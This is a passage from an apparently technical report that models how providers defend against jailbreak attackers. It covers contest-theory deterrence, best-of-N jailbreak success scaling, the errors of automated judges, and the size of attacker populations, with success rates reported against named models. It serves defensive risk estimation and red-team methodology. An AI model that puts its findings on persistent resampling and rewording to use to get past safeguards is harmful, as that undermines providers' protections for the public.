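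Deterrence also requires attackers to know how strong the defence is. Hausken and Bier find that an advantaged defender may deter attacks by moving first but is still attacked when it moves second. A provider that moves first but hides its safeguards loses much of this advantage. Suppose its defence is 10,000 but 200 attackers believe it is 2,500. Each spends 2,500 expecting a 50% chance of success but has only a 20% chance, so the provider can expect 40 successful attacks, whereas a visible defence would have led to none.

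Attackers who can't see the defence may still guess correctly what the provider would choose. In effect, the two sides then move at the same time, and each attacker's chance of success when harms are separate becomes:

cv/(cv + nLθ)

This chance falls as n grows but never reaches zero. With the earlier numbers, successes keep rising towards a limit of 100. If all attackers stayed away, the provider would be tempted to spend less on defence. Attackers can foresee this, so a hidden defence never deters them all. In practice, a provider can help deter attackers by publishing evidence of how hard its safeguards are to break, while keeping secret the details that might lower θ by showing attackers where to aim.

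Some attackers enjoy the attempt, which lowers their net cost of effort. If enjoyment offsets half of every dollar they spend, full deterrence takes a defence of 20,000 instead of 10,000. If it offsets the whole dollar, no defence deters them. They put in whatever time they have, and the provider can only lower their odds of success. Suppose 600 hobbyists each put in effort worth 100 against a defence of 10,000. Each has about a 1% chance of success, so about six succeed.

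*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different game. Attacks that rarely succeed can remain attractive when another attempt takes almost no money or effort, so reducing the success rate doesn't always stop people trying. The paper suggests penalising attackers whether or not they succeed, which gives them more to lose by trying and could deter hobbyists whom strong safeguards alone would not.

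The model also keeps θ constant, although attackers can learn to evade a particular defence. Bono allows for this by making each unit of defence less effective as attackers invest more in evasion. A stronger defence gives attackers more to gain from evading it, so defence spending can be part of why they make that investment. If attackers' learning reduced θ from 1 to 0.5, full deterrence would cost twice as much.

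The table compares expected successes when each does separate harm. Every row uses the earlier values except where it states a change.

| Assumption | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers see the defence | 9.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Attackers don't see the defence but guess it correctly | 9.1 | 33.3 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Enjoyment repays half of the attackers' effort | 9.8 | 43.8 | 75 | 100 |
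| The cost of defence grows in step with n (c = n/100) | 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| The attackers divide the defence among them | 9.95 | 49.8 | 99.5 | 199 |
| All-pay auction instead of the ratio form | 10 | 50 | 100 or 0 | 0 |

In the auction row, attackers can win for certain by slightly outspending a visible defence, so a partial defence gains the provider nothing. The provider therefore lets every attacker succeed unless there are more than 100, when the total harm exceeds the cost of full deterrence. At exactly 100, the two choices cost the same.

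Only the first and last rows reach zero successes at 200 attackers. A modeller should therefore expect more attackers to lead to fewer breaches only if there is evidence that attackers can see the defence, that one defence protects against all of them, and that its cost doesn't grow with their number.

### Defending several fronts

So far the provider has had one defence to choose. If it offers the same model through several products, an attacker needs to get past the safeguards on only one of them. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a contest in which a defender has to hold every front and an attacker needs to win just one. It shows that with enough fronts the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if the defender has an advantage on each, and that the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

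Kovenock and colleagues prove that this contest has only one equilibrium and give exact formulas for it. Both sides choose their spending at the same time, and the ratio form with m = 1 decides each front separately. If the defender values holding every front at 200 and the attacker values a breach at 40, the defender holds any one front with probability 200/240, or 83%. With four fronts, the probability of holding them all is (200/240)⁴, or 48%. With six or more fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero, and with 11, the defender gives up half the time.

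Hausken treats the same problem as one of reliability engineering. A series system works only if all its parts work, and a parallel system works if any part does. Layers of safeguards form a parallel system, even when they check the same request one after another, because one working layer is enough to stop the request. Separate products that lead to the same model form a series system, because the safeguards on all of them have to work.

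The arrangement of barriers can matter more than the resources an attack takes, and adding a second barrier can help either side. Suppose both sides value the outcome equally, but attacking takes twice the resources that defending does. The formulas of Kovenock and colleagues imply that the attacker wins 33% of the time against a single barrier, 56% against two separate products, and 12.5% against two layers that both have to fail.

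Hausken predicts that a badly disadvantaged side gives up completely and the other wins with almost no effort. This outcome isn't stable, because once the stronger side stopped making an effort, the weaker one would have a reason to return. In the equilibrium that Kovenock and colleagues describe, the disadvantaged side gives up only some of the time, so the other has to keep up its effort. In the two-layer example, the attacker stays out half the time.

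Hausken also finds that adding more and more layers to every route eventually gives the defender the best possible result, however many routes there are. This holds only if the layers fail independently.

The choice of formula also changes how attackers behave. Under the ratio form, the first dollar spent on a front adds the most to the attacker's chance of winning it, so in equilibrium the attacker targets every front. Kovenock and Roberson, in *Terrorism and the Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, replace the ratio form with the all-pay auction and find that the attacker strikes at most one front, chosen at random. The defender can't predict which one, so it still has to protect them all. A provider that sees attacks on only one product should therefore not conclude that the others are safe.

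### How people play these contests

Kovenock and colleagues tested both predictions with 96 students at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender divided tokens among four targets. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker won 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Half of the sessions used the ratio form with m = 1, and the others used the auction.

| Contest and attacker's prize | Attacker's tokens per target, predicted and actual | Attacker's wins, predicted and actual | Attacked at most one target | Attacked all four |
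|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, 40 | 3.2 and 4.4 | 52% and 51% | 54% | 24% |
| Ratio form, 80 | 5.3 and 7.8 | 74% and 68% | 51% | 32% |
| Auction, 40 | 4.0 and 4.4 | 40% and 33% | 89% | 6% |
| Auction, 80 | 6.3 and 7.7 | 69% and 68% | 81% | 12% |

Attackers usually concentrated on one target, as the auction theory predicted. Under the ratio form they should always have attacked all four, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. The researchers suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need to win, whatever the formula. If so, a provider that sees attackers persisting with one approach can't tell from that alone which contest function fits.

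Under the ratio form, attackers seem to have earned less by concentrating on one target. When the prize was 40 and the researchers excluded the most extreme spending, attacking a single target earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacking all four earned 6.7. But with all the data included, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1, and with the larger prize the gap disappeared. The evidence that attackers chose badly is therefore weaker than the evidence that they departed from the theory.

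Both sides also overspent, by 21% to 47% on average under the ratio form. Their chances of winning were still fairly close to the predictions, partly because the ratio form depends on relative spending and both sides overspent. One explanation the researchers mention for the overspending is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. For a provider, this suggests that a defence just strong enough to deter attackers who care only about the prize may not deter real ones.

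Defenders adapted less than the theory predicted. When the attacker's prize doubled under the ratio form, they should have cut their average spending per target from 16.1 to 13.1 tokens, but they kept spending about 19 and lost money on average. Larger prizes did lead to more attack effort and more breaches, so the experiment supports the direction of the predictions better than their exact amounts. It had only one attacker at a time, and students playing for small sums may behave differently from companies or criminals.

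### What game models of jailbreaking do instead

Most published game models of jailbreaking describe a conversation or a training process, with one attacker and one defender. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, represent a dialogue as a tree of moves. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds to it, as in the provider's model above. The defender can accept, reject or redirect a request, and the attacker chooses the next message after seeing the response. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other ending gives both 0.

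This framework can show why a response that looks safe may lead to trouble several turns later. Han and Zhu use it to design a defence that simulates an attacker's likely next messages and blocks the dangerous ones in advance. The framework's payoffs don't include the attacker's effort or the number of attackers, so it can't show when attackers would give up. The payoffs also give the defender the same score for refusing a request as for answering a harmless one. By that measure, refusing everybody would be a perfect defence, whereas c in the contest model includes the harm of wrongly refusing ordinary users.

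Other researchers use games to train safer models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one player writes prompts, the other answers them, and a reward model scores each exchange. The paper proves that at equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, but acknowledges that training is unlikely to reach that equilibrium exactly. *MAGIC* (2026) proves a similar property for a game in which the defender responds after seeing the prompt. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and keeps the attacker for later testing.

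These training games describe an ideal endpoint at which no attack works. A provider deciding how much to spend needs to know what happens before then, while some attacks still work and each takes effort to find. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) comes closer to this situation by giving the defender a limited capacity to recognise harmful requests, but its payoff measures how well an answer serves the attacker's purpose.

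Majumdar and Chavan's model is the closest to the one in this section because it combines a contest success function with costs on both sides. It has a single attacker, and the extension to n attackers is this report's own. Majumdar and Chavan chose their parameters for illustration rather than fitting them to data on real attacks, and the same is true of v, L, c and θ here. The formulas can therefore show how breaches respond to a change in the defence or the number of attackers, but can't predict how many breaches a particular provider will have.

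## Estimating how success grows with repeated attempts

A contest formula needs a measure of effort. For an attacker who wants the model to answer one harmful request, the simplest measure is the number of attempts, N. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one works follows the same formula as for many independent attackers:

1 − (1 − p)^N

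Testers usually try a set of requests. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share that the model answers at least once in N attempts. In best-of-N sampling, testers vary each request across repeated attempts and count it as a success if any attempt works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 89% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 attempts per request. Both models are now old, but the shape of the curve still matters. Growth roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unanswered requests by about the same factor.

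A high ASR@N is a weaker result than a universal jailbreak, because a different attempt may have worked on each request. An attacker with ten questions may therefore have to search for a working attempt ten times.

### Why hard requests dominate the average

The power law is puzzling because the formula above predicts much faster growth. Each further attempt multiplies a request's chance of remaining unanswered by 1 − p, so that chance should fall exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They found that the chance of failure fell exponentially for each individual request, and that only the average over all the requests followed a power law.

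For example, suppose the model has a 10% chance of answering one request on each attempt and a 0.1% chance of answering another, an average of about 5%. After 100 attempts, it has almost certainly answered the first, but there is a 90% chance that it hasn't answered the second. The chance that a request is still unanswered therefore averages about 45%. If both requests had a 5% chance per attempt, that average would be about 0.6%.

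With many requests, those still unanswered after N attempts are mostly the ones with a chance below about 1/N. The average then depends on how many such requests there are. Suppose that near p = 0, the density of requests is C × p^(b − 1), where C and b are constants. Adding up the density from 0 to 1/N gives the share of requests with a chance below 1/N:

(C/b) × N^(−b)

This is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a density produces a power law and, under mild conditions, that no other density does. Halving the unanswered share takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, and four times as many if b is 0.5.

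The one exception in the data was Meta's Llama 3 8B. Attackers' success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that attackers got an answer to every request within the allowed attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

One suggested reason power laws turn up so often is that designers of test sets deliberately include requests of varying difficulty. Another is that researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns. The exponent therefore depends partly on the test set, and a provider can't assume that real attackers' requests would produce the same one.

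### The Beta-mixture law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method, which they call SABER. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance p, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Its density is:

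p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A request with chance p remains unanswered after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying this by the density simply raises the power of (1 − p) by N, so the average over all requests is:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the last bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives the power law:

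1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

A small α means that many requests are nearly impossible, so success grows slowly. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their formula implies this.)

The table compares a set of requests that each have a 1% chance of success with a set whose chances follow a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution, which also has a mean of 1%.

| Attempts per request, N | ASR@N if every request has a 1% chance | ASR@N if chances follow Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
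|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Almost exactly 100% | 93% |

A test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish these two sets. In the second, half of the requests have a chance of success below about 0.5% per attempt, and 8% have a chance below 0.01%. That 8% makes up most of the requests still unanswered after 10,000 attempts. Reaching an ASR of 99% takes 459 attempts per request in the first set and about 490,000 in the second. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of many different requests is more likely to succeed, because one easy request is enough.

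The figures in the table come from the exact formula. The simple power law would give 30% instead of 43% at N = 100, because N isn't yet large compared with β. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, here N + 49.25, which gives 43%.

The test covered 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated judges. Ten thousand attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests established the true ASR@1000. The method then predicted it from only 100 attempts per request, and was off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

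The simplest alternative was wrong by 12.04 points. It puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In one combination, the true figure was 88.0%, the simple method predicted 65.4%, and SABER predicted 88.9%.

The version that performed best starts from the ASR already measured at n attempts and uses α only for the growth after that:

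predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if ASR@100 is 43% and α is 0.5, the prediction for 10,000 attempts is 94%, close to the exact 93%.

The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across the 12 combinations. At the lower value, halving the unanswered share takes about 100 times as many attempts, and at the higher value only 1.6 times as many. The ranking of attacks can therefore change as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A provider that ranks threats by their success on a single attempt may therefore rank them wrongly for persistent attackers.

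The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption with mixed statistical support. It passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate in the other three, but they covered only a tenfold increase in attempts.

### Three views of what happens at large N

If the power law continued indefinitely, there would always be some requests hard enough to slow the average. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can remove this slow tail. In their formula, the unanswered share after N attempts is approximately:

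C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν plays the same role as α. The new parameter, μ, depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance above zero, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

A small minimum chance of success per attempt can make a large difference. If every attempt in the Beta example had an additional, independent 0.1% chance of success, the unanswered share would be 8% instead of 22% after 1,000 attempts, and 0.0003% instead of 7% after 10,000.

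Halder and colleagues compared Llama and OLMo models with and without attack text optimised by an algorithm. Without it, success grew polynomially, as in a power law. With it, weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B showed the exponential term, while a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law. These results describe the shape of the curves, and the group's June 2026 summary doesn't give an error for forecasts beyond the fitted data.

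Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the explanation for the crossover. His model comes from the physics of glass, where a particle trapped in a dip has to get over a barrier to escape. Each request has a baseline barrier A, and each variation of the prompt adds a random barrier h. The chance that one answer is harmful is:

e^(−A − h/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The chance of success is capped at 1. Averaging over the variations gives each request an effective barrier E and a chance of e^(−E) per attempt. E roughly follows a normal distribution across requests, so the chances roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. As a result, the exponent rises slowly with N instead of staying fixed.

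Biroli measured this rise on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 400 requests from AdvBench, another standard set, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures in that range, so one unusually hard request can't explain the rise.

He tested the model on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 or 400 requests for each. For two of them, he fitted the curve to 100 variations of each request, with 300 answers to each variation, and predicted the results for up to 10,000 variations with one answer each. His predictions of the unanswered share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta law.

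| Curve | Models | Requests | Attempts per request | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B | 159 | Up to 10,000 | On synthetic data, about a tenth of the usual relative error in the exponent |
| Beta mixture | GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 159 | Fit at 100, test at 1,000 | 1.66 percentage points of ASR |
| Crossover to exponential | Llama and OLMo models, GPT-Turbo-4.5 | AdvBench and other sets; no number in the summary | No range in the summary | None in the summary |
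| Drifting exponent | Five open models, two of them in the long test | 100 or 400 (400 in the long test) | Fit to 100 variations with 300 answers each, test up to 10,000 variations with one answer each | A factor of about 1.2 in the unanswered share |

The errors in the second and fourth rows are on different scales. If the true unanswered share is 1%, a forecast of 2% is off by a factor of two but by only one percentage point. The Beta law can therefore do well on Feng and colleagues' measure and badly on Biroli's. In both studies, when SABER is wrong, it tends to underestimate the ASR, as a fixed exponent would if the true one were rising.

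Biroli attributes the crossover to the limited number of requests in a test. Once a model has answered all but the hardest request, that request alone determines the average failure rate, which then falls exponentially with further attempts. This must eventually happen in any finite set where every request has some chance of being answered. The disagreement is about whether the exponential term would remain in a much larger set.

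Comparing sets of different sizes can help show whether the exponential term comes from the hardest request in the sample or from a real minimum chance of success. If the hardest request causes it, the term should appear at larger N in larger sets, which are likely to include harder requests. A real minimum would make it appear at about the same N in any large set. When Biroli drew random subsets of his requests, the term appeared at larger N as the subsets grew.

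Biroli's result is good evidence about his own data but doesn't show that Halder and colleagues are wrong. His model covers attempts that vary a prompt independently and at random, and he explicitly excludes attacks that use earlier results to improve the prompt. Halder and colleagues found their exponential term using text produced by attacks of that excluded kind, and such attacks might really give every request a minimum chance of success. Biroli's main tests also altered the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user of a commercial model can't do. However, a smaller test with altered text gave the same general pattern.

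The choice of curve matters most when a modeller extrapolates far beyond the tested number of attempts. Suppose a test finds an ASR of 1% after one attempt and 43% after 100. A Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution and a log-normal distribution can both match these figures, but at 1,000 attempts they predict an ASR of 78% and 88% respectively. At 10,000 attempts, the predicted share of requests still unanswered is 7% under the Beta distribution and 0.3% under the log-normal, a difference of about twentyfold. A modeller can reasonably use the Beta distribution for up to about ten times the tested number of attempts, but beyond that should report the range across several curves.

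### Choosing requests and attempts

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between testing more requests and making more attempts at each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. α describes how requests differ, so further attempts at the same few requests reveal little about it.

The difference was small in their real data. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average forecast error was 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 attempts each and 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each. With about 800 attempts, 80 requests with 10 attempts each was the best option they tried.

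These results depend on successes being fairly common. In the simulation, the average chance of success per attempt was 9%. If it were 0.01%, as it might be for a well-protected system, 10,000 attempts would produce one success on average, which is far too few to fit a curve. The tester should therefore run a small trial first and increase the number of attempts until successes appear on many different requests.

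The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Biroli distinguishes new variations of a prompt from repeated answers to the same variation. If a variation faces a high barrier, all the answers to it are likely to fail, so repeating it adds less than trying a new one. Attempts can also take different amounts of effort. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack by the amount of computation they use. This is closer than a count of attempts to the effort x in a contest formula, which is often in dollars.

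Difficulty may also depend on the subject. When Biroli divided 200 HarmBench requests into six categories, the typical chance of success per attempt ranged from about 2% to 7% under his main judge, though the differences weren't statistically significant under stricter judging. A provider worried mainly about biological weapons should fit a separate curve to requests on that subject, since including easier requests would raise the average success rate and hide how hard the biological weapons requests are.

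### Requests that the model never answers

After 100 attempts per request, some requests will usually have no successes. Their true chance of success on each attempt could be anything from zero to a few percent. If the chance is 1%, all 100 attempts will fail 37% of the time, and the 95% upper limit after 100 failures is about 3%.

Leaving out requests with too few successes to fit individually makes the model look easier to attack than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Biroli estimated the typical chance of success per attempt at 13% without these requests and 6% with them. Setting their chances to zero makes the model look harder to attack than it is, which is why the simple method in Feng and colleagues' test predicted too little growth.

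A better approach is to record the result as no successes in n attempts and use the fitted distribution to determine how likely each possible chance of success is. Feng and colleagues do this by fitting α and β directly to the number of successes on each request, so their method also works when some requests have had more attempts than others. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly fit the share of requests whose chances of success are too small for the test to measure.

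Some requests may really be impossible, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a share π of requests with zero chance. The Beta law then applies only to the rest:

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (ASR@N for the other requests)

If 20% of requests can never succeed (π = 20%), the ASR in the earlier example levels off at 80%, and after 10,000 attempts it is 74% instead of 93%. A short test can't distinguish an impossible request from one with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the tester should calculate the forecast with several values of π. Even 10,000 attempts may not be enough to distinguish them. In Biroli's test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had still not given an answer that both judges considered harmful to 43 of 400 requests after 10,000 attempts.

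The forecast should also include the uncertainty in α. If ASR@100 is 43% and the 95% interval for α runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the forecast for 10,000 attempts ranges from 91% to 96%. This range assumes the Beta law is correct. The log-normal curve that matched the same test results gave 99.7%, well above the range.

### How judge errors add up

Researchers use software to judge which answers are harmful because people can't read millions of them. If the software wrongly counts a harmless answer as a success with probability f, the chance of at least one such mistake in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that if f is 1%, the software would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. After 100 attempts, the figure would be 63%.

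The judge's false positives matter most for the hardest requests. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.1% per attempt and the judge's false positive rate f is 1%. After 100 attempts, the true chance of at least one success is about 10%, but the judge would report one about 67% of the time, so the result would mostly reflect the judge's errors.

The same paper reports a test in which Llama 2-7B received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. A judge that only looked for common refusal phrases counted a success on every request. A trained classifier counted successes on 80% of them, a language model with detailed instructions on 50%, and an informal manual check on about 42%. Some of the non-refusals were incoherent text containing words from the request.

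Biroli checked 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that his main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that the main judge alone had flagged were harmful.

These mistakes can also create a false exponential crossover, because they give every request a minimum chance of an apparent success. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli's main judge flagged about 1.4% of answers, almost all of them wrongly, and the curve became exponential after roughly 100 attempts. With the stricter judge, he expected this to happen only after about 20,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues also used an automated judge, so its mistakes could explain part of the exponential term they found.

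Judges can also miss harmful answers. In Biroli's check, 3 of the 96 answers that neither judge had flagged were harmful. The sample is small, but about 3.8 million answers went unflagged in that test, so even a 1% error rate would mean 38,000 missed answers. That would exceed the roughly 29,000 harmful answers that his figures imply among all those that either judge flagged. A stricter judge reduces false successes but may lead a provider to undercount real ones.

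Human reviewers should check every flagged answer on requests with only a few apparent successes, because one mistake there can change the result for the whole request. They should also check a random sample of the answers the judge did not flag, to estimate how many successes it misses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends running the unmodified requests the same number of times, which shows how much of an attack's success comes from repetition alone. Where possible, the final judge should differ from any judge that guided the attack, since an attacker can learn to satisfy a judge without getting a useful answer.

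### Systems protected by classifiers

Neither Feng and colleagues nor Biroli added separate input and output classifiers to the models they tested, so their curves mostly describe how refusal training fails over repeated attempts. Adding a classifier can change the shape of the curve as well as lower it.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 10% of attempts, and a classifier misses 10% of those answers. One attempt then succeeds 1% of the time. If the classifier's misses are random, ASR@1000 is almost 100%. If instead the classifier misses every harmful answer to one tenth of requests and catches every harmful answer to the rest, ASR@1000 is only 10%, and further attempts don't raise it. A test with one attempt per request would give 1% in both cases.

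Real classifiers probably fall between these extremes. A classifier may always give the same verdict on the same text, but each new variation may change the verdict. Variations that get past the model may also tend to get past the classifier, so only repeated attempts against the whole system can show how its ASR grows. Even then, the result describes an attacker who can keep trying, but a provider that bans accounts may stop most people long before their thousandth attempt.

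Even if every attempt fails, testers can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If they make 100 attempts at each of 100 requests and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the average chance of success per attempt on those requests is below about 0.03%. For any given average, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same chance of success, so ASR@1000 for the same attack is at most about 26%. This is a weak guarantee after 10,000 failed attempts, and it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a better method than the testers used.

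## Scaling from one attacker to a population

One person who makes 10,000 attempts can have a very different chance of a breach from 1,000 people who make ten attempts each, even though the total is the same. The 1,000 people differ in their goals and skills, but they all attack the same safeguards.

The table gives the chance of at least one success under five assumptions. In every row, an average attempt has a 0.01% chance of working, so 10,000 attempts produce one success on average.

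| What makes some attempts likelier to work | One person, 10,000 attempts | 1,000 people, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every attempt has a 0.01% chance | 63% | 63% |
| Skill: one person in 100 has a 1% chance per attempt, and the rest have none | 1% | 62% |
| Requests: one request in 100 has a 1% chance per attempt, the rest have none, and everyone asks for something different | 1% | 62% |
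| Requests, as above, but everyone asks for the same thing | 1% | 1% |
| Safeguards: one version in ten has a weakness that gives every attempt a 0.1% chance, and the rest have none | 10% | 10% |

One person brings the same skill and the same request to every attempt. If they aren't skilled enough or the model will never grant the request, more attempts don't help, but a group of 1,000 people will probably include about ten who are skilled enough or who ask for something the model will give. A crowd doesn't have this advantage when the uncertainty is about the safeguards, because everyone faces the same version. The arrangement of attempts also matters when researchers compare attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing both the arrangement and the number of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

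Even people who want the same thing rarely phrase it identically. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries, none designed as an attack. Rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case with Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A crowd of attackers will try, without planning to, many wordings that a lone attacker would have to think up.

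A single formula covers every row of the table:

chance of at least one success = Σ π_w × [1 − (1 − q_w)ⁿ]

Here π_w is the probability that the safeguards are in state w, for example with or without a weakness, and q_w is an average attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in that state. The modeller averages over skills and requests when calculating q_w, because each attacker has their own, and averages over the state of the safeguards last, because all the attackers share it.

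### How a small correlation changes the result

In the earlier example, 1,000 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If instead only one in ten versions of the safeguards has a weakness, and each attacker has a 1% chance against a version with the weakness and no chance against the others, the chance of any success falls to 10%. When the version has the weakness, about ten attackers succeed on average.

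This change comes from a tiny correlation between attackers' outcomes. The probability that any two attackers both succeed is 0.1 × 0.01², or 0.001%, compared with 0.0001% if they were independent. Dividing the difference by the variance of one attacker's outcome, 0.001 × 0.999, gives a correlation of 0.009. This is hard to notice when comparing attackers two at a time, but it matters for 1,000 attackers because they form almost half a million pairs.

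| Attackers | Expected successes | Chance of any success, independent | Chance of any success, shared weakness | Average cluster, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 10% | 100 |

When many attackers can exploit the same weakness, going from 1,000 attackers to 10,000 makes clusters of successful attacks larger but hardly more frequent. Their frequency depends more on the number of model versions. If each version has an independent 10% chance of a weakness, the chance that at least one of ten versions has one is 65%. In practice, a new version probably inherits much of its training and many of its classifiers from the last, so a weakness may persist through several versions or be absent from all of them.

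A provider can look for clustering in its own records. Suppose it releases a new version each month and always faces 1,000 attackers. The variance of the monthly count of successes is about 1 if the attackers succeed independently and about 10 if they exploit the same weaknesses. The chance of a year without any success is about six in a million in the first case and 28% in the second. Such a year is therefore good evidence against the independent model, but it provides little evidence that next month's version is safe.

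### The best of n attackers

For harms that follow the best-shot rule, the outcome depends on the skill of the best attacker. That skill usually rises with population size, and how fast it rises depends on the tail of the skill distribution, meaning how quickly very skilled people become rare.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, sorts tails into three types. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes them with a single number, ξ. A negative ξ means there is an upper limit, zero means the tail shrinks exponentially, and a positive ξ means a heavy tail, which shrinks only as a power law. The table gives an example of each type. Skill is the speed at which someone finds jailbreaks, with an average of 1. Each entry is the skill level that one attacker in n exceeds, which is a typical value for the most skilled of n attackers.

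| Skill distribution | ξ | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | −1 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Pareto, a heavy-tailed distribution | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

If an average attacker takes 1,000 hours to find a jailbreak, the best attacker in a million takes about 500 hours, 72 hours or two hours, depending on how skill is distributed among attackers. A trial with 100 people could hardly distinguish the distribution that gives 72 hours from the one that gives two, because the best of 100 people would take about the same time under both.

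Measuring the tail directly takes a lot of data. Zhou studied the toxicity of models' answers rather than attackers' skill, but the statistical problem is the same. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. A standard test of fit had not revealed the problem in the pilot data.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two groups takes about 1,570 extreme cases in each. If the extreme cases are the top 5%, each group needs about 31,400 members. The choice of scale also matters. What looked like a heavy tail in Zhou's data largely disappeared after a change of scale, because the original scores, like an attacker's chance of success, couldn't exceed 1.

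### What surveys and competitions reveal about attackers

The size of the population depends heavily on who counts as an attacker. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* began with a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024, of whom about 36% used a chatbot at least weekly. Among the weekly users who completed the main survey, about 28% had tried to get something that a chatbot had refused to give, half of them more than once. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, so the same share would be about 280 million people. Many of them probably wanted nothing harmful (one respondent said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request). The number of serious attackers could be much closer to the 1,000 in the earlier examples.

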